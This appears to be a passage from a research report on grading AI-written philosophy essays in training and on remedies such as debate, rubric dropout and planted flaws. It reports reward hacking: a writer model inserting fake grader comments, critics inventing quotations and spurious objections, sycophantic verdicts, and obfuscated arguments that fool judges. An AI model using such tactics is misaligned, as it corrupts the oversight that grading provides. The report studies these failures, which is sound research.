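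Philosophy also has an advantage over the tasks in some experiments from other fields. Wen and colleagues' reward models had to score answers about stories they couldn't see, but an essay on free will normally puts its reasoning on the page, so a grader can check from the essay alone whether the conclusion follows. No missing document, however, would settle a contested premise, such as the one that makes every unpredictable choice free. Philosophy should therefore be less exposed to sophistry that depends on invented evidence, and more exposed to the kind that depends on an attractive but doubtful premise.

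### Philosophers as graders

Surveys show that philosophers seldom agree on conclusions. Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to 931 philosophers at 99 departments in 2009, and 100 questions to 1,785 philosophers in a 2020 follow-up. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that opinion was divided on most of the classic questions, including free will.

This matters if a rubric asks whether a premise is true. With the 60–40 split imagined above, the chance that two philosophers picked at random agree about the premise is

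0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

which is barely better than tossing a coin. But the surveys asked what philosophers believe, not how good they find particular arguments, so they don't contradict Cooper and colleagues.

More troublingly, details with no bearing on the truth can change philosophers' judgments. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios tested the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means would not be. The order influenced all three groups about equally. It also substantially affected whether the philosophers then endorsed the general principles behind the scenarios.

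Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than academics from other fields. They used the trolley problem and a puzzle about a disease outbreak, in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or lives lost. Making philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects. A guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that the order effect remained after accounting for philosophers' self-reported expertise and familiarity with the cases, and that later research has confirmed it.

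Tobia et al. note that the evidence against philosophers' intuitions is limited and concerns some kinds of case rather than philosophical judgment in general. Philosophers' expertise may also lie in analysing arguments rather than in their first reactions to cases. A philosopher whose opinion of the trolley problem depends on the order of the scenarios could still notice that a key word in an essay has changed its meaning, an ability the experiments didn't test.

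Cooper and colleagues have some evidence that careful checking does improve ratings of arguments. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.123, on a measure that combines the gaps across all the qualities. After she rechecked most of them, before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. She could also consult the ratings of the best model graders, but the researchers thought that this helped much less than the second look. (Her own final ratings counted toward the average, which flatters both figures.)

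Order and wording could still distort training. A developer can shuffle the order in which graders read the essays so that its effects average out, but the writer model chooses the order and wording of the examples inside each essay. If readers accept a principle more readily when one case comes before another, drafts that use that order will score higher, and training will reinforce it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

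### Hard questions in law

Law is a useful comparison because judges also have to choose between arguments without an answer key. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each case, which the paper treats as a sign that competent experts could disagree about the answer.

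Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits of the cases mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. They measured how persuadable a judge was by how far the results departed from that:

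persuadability = |wins for one advocate − wins for the other| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials against another, persuadability would be (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. It is 0 when the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs, the better advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two arguments. In a separate test, a judge first decided a case without seeing any arguments, then saw one for the opposite side. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

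| Judge | Wins for the better advocate in the most uneven pairing | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looked the hardest to persuade when it was given both sides, but that was probably because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. Reversing the order of the arguments usually changed its verdict, and most one-sided arguments persuaded it. A developer who chose a grader because skilled writing didn't sway it could therefore end up with one that can't tell which argument is better.

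The two Claude Sonnet set-ups had a different weakness. In the last column's test, Claude wasn't shown its earlier verdict. When the opposing argument instead came as a user's reply to that verdict, Claude changed the verdict in 55% to 66% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute these changes to sycophancy. A grader that scores essays outside a conversation would avoid that particular pressure.

The results are more worrying for graders that judge conclusions than for those that judge arguments. A judge shouldn't decide who owes money by which side has the better writer, but a philosophy grader choosing the better of two essays should favour the better advocate, provided the advantage comes from better reasoning. Suttle and Lillis couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from reasoning. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without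 the summary in all eight comparisons, so the content must have made some difference, but most of the differences were small.

Human experts didn't provide a firm standard either. Two law graduates judged which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge, with both arguments in a pair supporting the same side of the same case. They agreed on only 100 pairs (56%), and guessing would produce about 50%. Their kappa of 0.12 is near the bottom of the range for Drucker and Mahowald's raters of philosophical counterexamples. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first among the advocates, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The comparison with philosophy is rough, because the graduates were predicting persuasion, and two short arguments for the same side may differ very little in quality.

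Law has resources that philosophy lacks. A grader can look up the statute and the earlier rulings an argument cites, and a court's decision settles a case for practical purposes even if scholars think it is wrong. Suttle and Lillis also had to look for split decisions to find hard questions, while a philosopher can find them in the first chapter of a textbook. Philosophy may therefore be more exposed than law mainly because more of its questions are hard, not because its hard questions are much harder to grade than law's.

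### Which parts of philosophy can a grader check?

An essay usually mixes several kinds of philosophical work, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of work | What a grader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal validity | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true |
| Exegesis (interpreting a text) | Whether the quoted words appear and fit their context | What an ambiguous passage means |
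| Counterexamples | Whether the case meets the proposed definition | Whether the concept really applies to the case |
| Weighing intuitions | Whether the author is consistent | How much each intuition should count |

Formal proofs are the easiest part of philosophy to check, and Dickens thinks AI could be useful there even if it is poor at the rest. For example, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no society can satisfy both liberalism and Pareto efficiency, which roughly means never choosing one outcome when everyone prefers another. A reader can verify every step. The proof shows that at least one requirement must be given up, but not which.

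A correct proof may still not be worth reading. Dickens had Claude write three new impossibility proofs, and they passed his quick check, but he found only one somewhat interesting. The second followed entirely from one definition, and the third was a trivial special case of Sen's result. A commenter noticed that the first proof introduced an assumption it never used. This was a very small test, and newer models would probably write better proofs, but a training reward for validity alone would still give trivial proofs full marks.

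Interpretation caused more trouble for Cooper and colleagues than differences in intuition did, even though exegesis looks easy to check when the text is available. In one of the disagreements that remained after hours of discussion, the raters still found each other's readings implausible. Vague critiques were a particular problem. Some model-written critiques seemed to make a good point by accident, but what followed revealed a misunderstanding of it, and the raters had to decide how much credit the opening deserved. Longer and more explicit critiques would help, because raters would be less likely to read into them a complicated argument that isn't there.

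Counterexamples can be partly checked. In Drucker and Mahowald's example, it was easy to confirm that make-believe has no fixed rules, and the only dispute was over whether it is a game.

Weighing intuitions is the hardest part of philosophy to check. Carlsmith describes the usual method as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. A grader can point out that an essay's principle conflicts with its own example, but can't easily determine which of the two the author should have given up. Two philosophers may each remove every inconsistency and still end up with different theories.

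A developer who penalised only the faults that can be checked would train the model to avoid invalid steps and false quotations, but not dubious premises. The model's essays might then contain fewer errors overall but rely more heavily on premises that nobody can check.

### If there is no objective answer

So far this report has assumed, in using the word "correct", that philosophical claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Carlsmith doubts that this holds for all of philosophy, especially ethics. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to that case, although people may still care a great deal about how it is done. He therefore aims for what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection.

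The definition of soundness would then need to change slightly for such questions, to require premises that people would still accept after careful reflection instead of true premises. Sophistry would still be possible, since an essay could win approval that its readers would withdraw once they had thought it through. Different people might also endorse different conclusions even after reflection, so which people the definition refers to becomes a serious question, which Carlsmith leaves open.

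Bentham's Bulldog suggests that this would make philosophy easier for AI, because what people would care about under other conditions is a fact that someone could in principle verify. In practice, nobody can observe the end of an ideal process of reflection. Dai's point about paths also applies here, since people who read the same arguments in a different order may settle on different views, and a model could influence the result by choosing what they read first. Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty for an advanced AI trying to avoid manipulating people. It may be able to predict how their answers will change with the way it asks a question, so asking them what they want doesn't solve the problem.

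He is more optimistic about ability. He thinks an AI that surpasses people at most things should eventually surpass them at philosophy too, and should know how people would extend their own concepts, though the timing may matter. He thinks the harder problem is disposition, or getting the AI to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse when it could do other kinds.

Graded training directly affects a model's disposition, because it rewards what the model writes and not what it knows. The models that prosecuted Old Bailey cases offer a small precedent. Teaching one of them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced its misconduct while it was still rewarded for persuasion. Similarly, a model much better at philosophy, if trained on a poor grader's scores, might still write an essay on free will whose flaws it could identify exactly.

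## Does an opposing critic keep the grader from being fooled?

If a model can identify the flaws in an essay, a developer could reward a second copy of the model for pointing them out. In debate training, a writer model produces an answer, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model, the grader, reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. The writer's reward is r, the share of gradings in which the grader accepts the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the grader accepts an essay on free will in six of eight gradings, the writer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

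Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that people can't judge unaided. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or compare every feature of the two places. Similarly, a grader who had missed the false premise in the lunch-order argument would probably notice it once a critic mentioned the colleague who always orders the same lunch.

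Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker graders answer questions about stories the graders couldn't read, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained the debaters, which raised accuracy by about 4%, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). According to the same DeepMind paper, debate was not significantly better than asking the grader directly when the debaters had no information the grader lacked. This is usually the case in philosophy, since the critic and the grader read the same essay.

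Without a critic, true claims may be little more persuasive than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued unopposed for true or false claims. People who were unsure of the answer, as many readers of philosophy are, found both kinds equally persuasive.

### Training with and without a critic

The best evidence for debate training comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model grader's scores.) The model played both writer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout and couldn't see the writer's or critic's private reasoning. The researchers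 kept the correct answers out of training, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Grader's reliability | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | Fell steadily | 72.6% | Fell |
| Grader with a critic | Stayed stable for much longer | 74.7% | Held |
| Correct answers | Not applicable | 77.3% | – |

Reliability here is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. The score was 72.6 after training on the grader's verdicts without the critic, 74.7 with the critic, and 77.3 after training on correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

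Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The writer learned to insert comments written as if by the grader or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The grader's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the writer did not impersonate the grader or a critic late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

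The gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Slower training may explain part of the result, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, which looks more like stability than a delayed decline.

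### How the critics won

The debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the grader favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post on the experiment, adds that accuracy collapsed. The main runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. But the cap may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In 150 words it can point out a division by zero, but it would struggle to state an objection to compatibilism and answer the obvious reply.

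Short critiques could still mislead. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and by late in training the critic rarely accepted a solution as correct. Some critiques identified steps the writer had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

When the researchers weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic became worse. It often invented quotations from the solution, and the grader accepted them. Letting the writer reply compensated for much of the grader's weakness, although the writer's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

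In a concurrent experiment by Wells et al., accuracy on mathematics problems rose during debate training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the grader rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the writer could no longer respond. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the starting model, which led Wells et al. to restrict its reasoning artificially.

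Accuracy can rise even as the grader gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the grader to reject 95% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones. The grader's verdicts are then nearly useless, but a correct solution still earns twice the average reward of a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, and they discard it after training because users see only the writer's first answer. This arrangement makes sense for mathematics. In philosophy, people also ask models for objections, and a model trained as both writer and critic would have practised writing specious ones. Using separate models would avoid this but take twice the memory.

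### Would a critic improve an essay?

The mathematics grader had to decide whether a final answer was right, and it could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. A critic of an essay on free will would have to help the grader judge the reasoning rather than a final answer.

For training to improve, the critic must lower the scores of bad essays more than those of good ones. These invented scores show how that could succeed or fail:

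| Critic | Sound essay | Specious essay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exposes a false premise | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Finds an equally damaging objection to any essay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns an essay's admissions against it | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the grader gives lower scores but is no better at telling the essays apart. The outcome in the last row is worse than having no critic. If a careful essay admits that its account of freedom has an odd implication about addiction, the critic can quote the admission and call it a fatal flaw. The writer would then learn to leave such admissions out.

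*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates without training and identified two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the grader has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The second condition is a problem in philosophy, where model graders have accepted bad objections like the one to Aunt Dahlia's first premise.

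Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may struggle to convince the grader. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train critics on solutions from a writer that was no longer being trained. Critics rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. Those rewarded for convincing the grader of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the grader was inconsistent or hard to sway.

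Philosophical essays also tend to combine several considerations, none of them decisive. In the debate format that Irving and colleagues describe, debaters follow a single line of argument, and one can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. That rule would be too harsh on an essay whose conclusion is still well supported without the flawed point. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they overstated their confidence in it.

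### A flaw that nobody can find

Some bad arguments are hard to refute even for a critic who knows the conclusion is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

In their simplest example, both debaters know that a very large number is not prime, but neither can factor it. The dishonest debater picks a suitable value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

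A philosophical version could go like this:

1. A newborn is not morally responsible for anything.
2. If someone is not morally responsible on one day, a single day's growth does not make them responsible on the next.
3. Therefore nobody is morally responsible at the age of 30.

The argument has about 11,000 steps when written out day by day. A critic who believes adults are responsible for their actions must think it goes wrong somewhere, but can't say on which day. If exactly one step is false, a grader who checked 100 steps at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Some philosophers would say instead that responsibility grows by degrees, but that doesn't make the flaw any easier to locate.

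The grader can't simply reject every argument of this form. A newborn is still the same organism the next day, and the same holds for each day after that, so the 30-year-old is the same organism as the newborn. Most people would accept that conclusion, and the argument has just as many small steps. In both cases, the critic can object that tiny errors may add up, and the writer can reply that every step anyone checks looks fine. Barnes and Christiano see no general way for a grader to tell the two kinds of case apart.

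Philosophers would recognise the argument about responsibility as a version of the sorites paradox, which uses the same reasoning to conclude that one grain of sand is a heap. A developer could warn the grader about that pattern. Slight shifts in the meaning of "control" from page to page of a long essay would be harder to spot.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a theoretical remedy in which the second debater estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true, instead of having to find the false part. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full test of this method with trained language models, on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Even if the method worked on those tasks, someone would still have to decide what probability to assign to a disputed philosophical premise.

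### There is always an objection

A critic can usually find a respectable objection to a philosophical essay without inventing a flaw. Even if the essay's argument is valid, the critic can reject the conclusion by rejecting a premise, and can choose which one. Suppose an essay argues that nobody is free because nobody controls the distant past. The critic can reply that people are obviously free sometimes, so freedom can't require control over the past. If the essay defended compatibilism instead, the critic could object that freedom does require that control. Both objections are respectable, so the grader learns little from seeing that the critic found one.

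The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has proposed a test of whether a philosophical argument succeeds, and it closely resembles debate training. As *Philosophical success* (Hanna, 2014) describes it, a proponent and an opponent argue before an audience that initially favours neither side. Everyone is highly intelligent and objective and has unlimited time. An argument succeeds if the proponent could use it to convince the audience. Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes this test.

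If he is right, and the grader accepts only essays that pass, a perfect critic would reduce every essay's score to zero. No draft would score above its group's average, so the writer would learn nothing. Irving and colleagues similarly warn that debate becomes useless if the winning strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Alexander objects that van Inwagen's account would require anyone who starts out agnostic about a philosophical claim to stay agnostic forever.

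Hanna replies that the result depends on how much evidence the audience demands. Van Inwagen often compares the audience to a criminal jury, which must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. If the audience only had to find the conclusion more likely true than not, some arguments could succeed despite the objections to them. A grader who likewise asked whether the critic had raised a reasonable doubt would fail nearly every essay, so it would be better to ask how much support the argument still provides after the objection. Sound essays could then score higher than unsound ones, provided the grader could judge how much an objection weakens an argument.

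### Debates without an answer key

A few experiments have used questions with no accepted answer, though none of those described here trained the debaters. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before a grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When both sides spoke at once, the grader chose the same position on a given question about 84.5% of the time, whoever defended it. With only one advocate, it did so 77.7% of the time.

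The researchers take this as a sign that the grader relied heavily on its existing opinions. But one position may often have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were fairly easy. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Either way, it is worrying that debaters who could choose their side often switched to the grader's when a description of the grader suggested that it disagreed with them. A writer model trained this way might learn to defend whatever its grader already believed.

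Models won more debates when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the grader favoured whoever spoke second, which would usually be the critic.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking the grader for its opinion after each statement, a check that needs no answer key. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end of the debate, the debate isn't working. But the opinion may also be stable only because the grader is stubborn. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for debates among models, similarly treats changes of position on moral trade-offs and policy questions as a measure of influence, not accuracy.

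The evidence on human graders comes from questions that do have answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Roughly half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single advocate did not help. The gain is encouraging, although guessing between the two options would give 50%. Results for model graders were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

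Style can still sway people when both sides speak. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about detective stories, a useful comparison because both sides interpreted the same evidence. The researchers gave one side jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong opening claim, then asked 369 people to name the culprit. These changes moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only changes that had swayed at least one model grader. It also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the new fallacies. A critic that responded to the rhetoric might have protected people better.

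As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment using debate to train a model on philosophical essays. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to extend debate training to tasks without clear answers and suggest using a stronger model as the reference grader. For philosophy, experts would also need to compare the debate-trained model's essays with those from a model trained without a critic.

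## What else might detect or reduce the drift?

Developers have other options besides adding a critic to the training loop. Some researchers have changed the rubric or how the grader reports its marks. Others have built tests that can reveal bad reasoning without an answer key, and a few writers would prefer not to train on graded arguments at all. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on philosophical writing.

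### Hiding part of the rubric

When every criterion counts at every training step, a trick that satisfies one of them is rewarded each time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that reward unreliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. They always kept at least three, and they scored all 16 drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the drafts during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference grader, applied full rubrics to answers on new prompts.

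Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model soon began to exploit its rubrics. In medicine, its reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader kept rising. In science, the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. The table gives average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

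| Criteria hidden | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores but made the later decline smaller. The science score still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The largest gains in science were on analytical criteria, such as those about limitations, where the share that the reference grader marked as met rose from 52.4% to 64.8%.

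The smaller gains could be luck, since the researchers trained most versions only once. They did train a 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden, and its average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with nothing hidden.

A small calculation shows why dropout might help. Suppose two drafts each lead their group's average by 3 points, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both drafts keep an average lead of 1.5 points, but the leads vary by different amounts:

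variance with one criterion = 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25

variance with three criteria = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.75

Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the reward for the one-trick draft is noisier, which slows learning, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The average leads stay equal, though, so dropout gives the model no new information about soundness. If an essay's confident tone wins undeserved credit on ten criteria, the essay will look like the broadly better draft. The method also needs long rubrics. The training rubrics here averaged nearly 30 criteria, but the rubric for the free-will essay has only three, which is too few to drop any.

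Long rubrics often contain similar criteria. If three criteria all ask for a reply to objections, hiding each with a 50% chance hides all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried hiding similar criteria together. This raised reference scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they highlight, but lowered them in an earlier pair of runs in one setting.

### Attacking the rubric before training

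*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks in advance for criteria that the rubric's author forgot, which dropout can't supply. One model writes an answer designed to earn full marks despite a serious defect. In one example, the rubric required only that the answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. A grader checks that the answer earns full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer makes sure the revision keeps the valid criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

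The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The hardened rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model had written in one go and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

Training on the hardened rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small models. The strongest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 76.5 to 78.7 on one general test, compared with 77.3 after training on ordinary rubrics. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, so this is a small increase in another model's ratings.

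In philosophy, the quality judge would be the weak point. In the lunch-order essay, it could probably confirm that the premise about prediction is false. But it would also have to take a side on the disputed premise about freedom, and its opinion would become part of the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. A judge that made Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia would confirm a defect that didn't exist, and training would discourage a good premise.

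### Is the most accurate grader the best one to train on?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that a training grader can agree more often with experts without producing a better model. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, varied how the training grader reported its marks, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

In one comparison, the grader either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight in which gpt-oss-20b was the training grader. Yet that grader was less accurate with ratings in all four settings where the researchers measured it against three stronger models. (They measured the accuracy of ratings by closeness to the stronger models' average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

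Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. If eight answers all satisfy the same criteria, true-or-false marking gives them equal rewards, so the update has nothing to reinforce. Ratings can still separate them. However, many of the improvements were small. One, from 0.158 to 0.164, was within the variation between repeated runs.

Having the grader give its mark before its explanation led to the best model in 12 of 16 settings, perhaps because a weak grader that starts with a mistaken explanation then gives a mistaken mark. Marking all the criteria at once took less computation but led to worse models in 10 of 16 comparisons, and it made the weaker grader more lenient.

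Finer marks could do harm in philosophy. If a grader can't tell which of two essays is sounder, a 7 for one and a 6 for the other may reflect only tone, which training would then reinforce. With true-or-false marks, both essays might have received the same mark, and training would have favored neither. To find out which format is better, a developer would have to train on both and have a trustworthy reference grader compare the resulting essays. The reference grader Zhang and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b, would be a poor choice because a compressed version of it ranked philosophical critiques only moderately better than chance.

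### Planting a flaw

Experimenters can test a grader on an unsettled question by deliberately adding a flaw to a good argument. For example, an essay defending compatibilism might use "she could have done otherwise" throughout to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. In a second copy, one late paragraph uses the phrase to mean that she could have done otherwise even if the past had been exactly the same. The copies read almost identically, but the second no longer supports its conclusion. A grader who gives both the same mark has missed the flaw, and experimenters can tell this without knowing whether compatibilism is true.

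*FindTheFlaws* (2025) supplies expert-validated errors in fields such as medicine, mathematics and science. The best models of the time already matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets. The exact location of an error was harder to agree on, even when both the correct and flawed answers were known. The damaged essay has the same problem, because the mistake could be in the paragraph that changes the meaning or in the one that draws the conclusion. Asking which copy is better, rather than where the mistake is, avoids this problem.

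Experimenters could look for drift by planting flaws in the writer model's own essays at several points in training and recording how much each flaw lowers the grade. If changing a term's meaning partway through an essay lowered the grade by 0.3 points at the start of training and 0.1 at the end, the grade would have become less dependent on the argument.

This test covers only flaws that both sides of a dispute would recognise. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than the flaws training selects, which are by definition those the grader missed. *FindTheFlaws* suggests that future datasets include errors from AI systems trained to avoid detection, which would be a tougher test.

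### Checking whether beliefs fit together

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers conflict with one another, without knowing the right answers. Cooper and colleagues do this with ACCoRD, the consistency test in their index. In each item, a model gives probabilities or preferences that must satisfy a constraint. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

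One type of constraint says that P(A), the probability of a claim A, must be at least P(A and B). Let A be "people have free will" and B be "earlier events fix every later one". One copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.5, and another copy gives "A and B" a probability of 0.6. But whenever both claims are true, people have free will, so the model's answers imply

P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(A and B) = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1

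and no probability can be negative. At least one of the answers is wrong, even though nobody has settled whether people have free will.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Here are two invented models that both pass:

| Claim | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events fix every later one | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| People have free will | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Each model's probabilities are coherent, but the models are confident of opposite views about free will. If the question has an answer, one model is badly wrong. Coherence rules out some combinations of beliefs, but many false combinations are still coherent.

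ACCoRD is therefore better at warning of drift than at ruling it out. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. A developer could run the test throughout training and investigate if consistency fell. A rise would offer little reassurance, since the model trained on its moral arguments became more consistent without judging any better. The test also examines a model's stated beliefs, and a model with coherent beliefs could still write specious essays.

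Rewarding coherence directly would invite a new kind of reward hacking. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy both the constraint above and the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.

### Keeping plausibility out of the reward

Wei Dai would prefer to train the model on something other than plausibility, have an independent reason to think it will be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to look for errors. This follows the logic of Goodhart's law. A plausible argument is some evidence of good reasoning if the model wasn't trained to sound plausible, but after such training the model may produce plausible arguments even when its reasoning is bad.

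A developer would have to use the test sparingly, because trying 16 training methods and keeping the one with the most plausible essays would be best-of-n sampling applied to methods instead of drafts. It would still select for plausibility far less strongly than a training run that grades hundreds of thousands of drafts.

Finding the other way to train is the harder problem. Ideally, Dai would start with a good understanding of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, which philosophers don't yet have. He is also interested in training models on tasks where philosophy would be useful for some other purpose, to see which ones produce anything like it.

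Bentham's Bulldog proposes comparing several ways of answering questions whose answers can be verified, then using the most successful one on philosophy. A developer could start on this now, although there is little evidence yet that success on such questions carries over to philosophy.

Dickens sketches a way to make models bad at defending falsehoods. A developer would train on human approval as usual, but where an answer is provably wrong, approval would count against it. In the simplest version, a right answer earns its approval score, a, and a wrong one loses the same amount. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right,

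expected reward = p × a − (1 − p) × a = (2p − 1) × a

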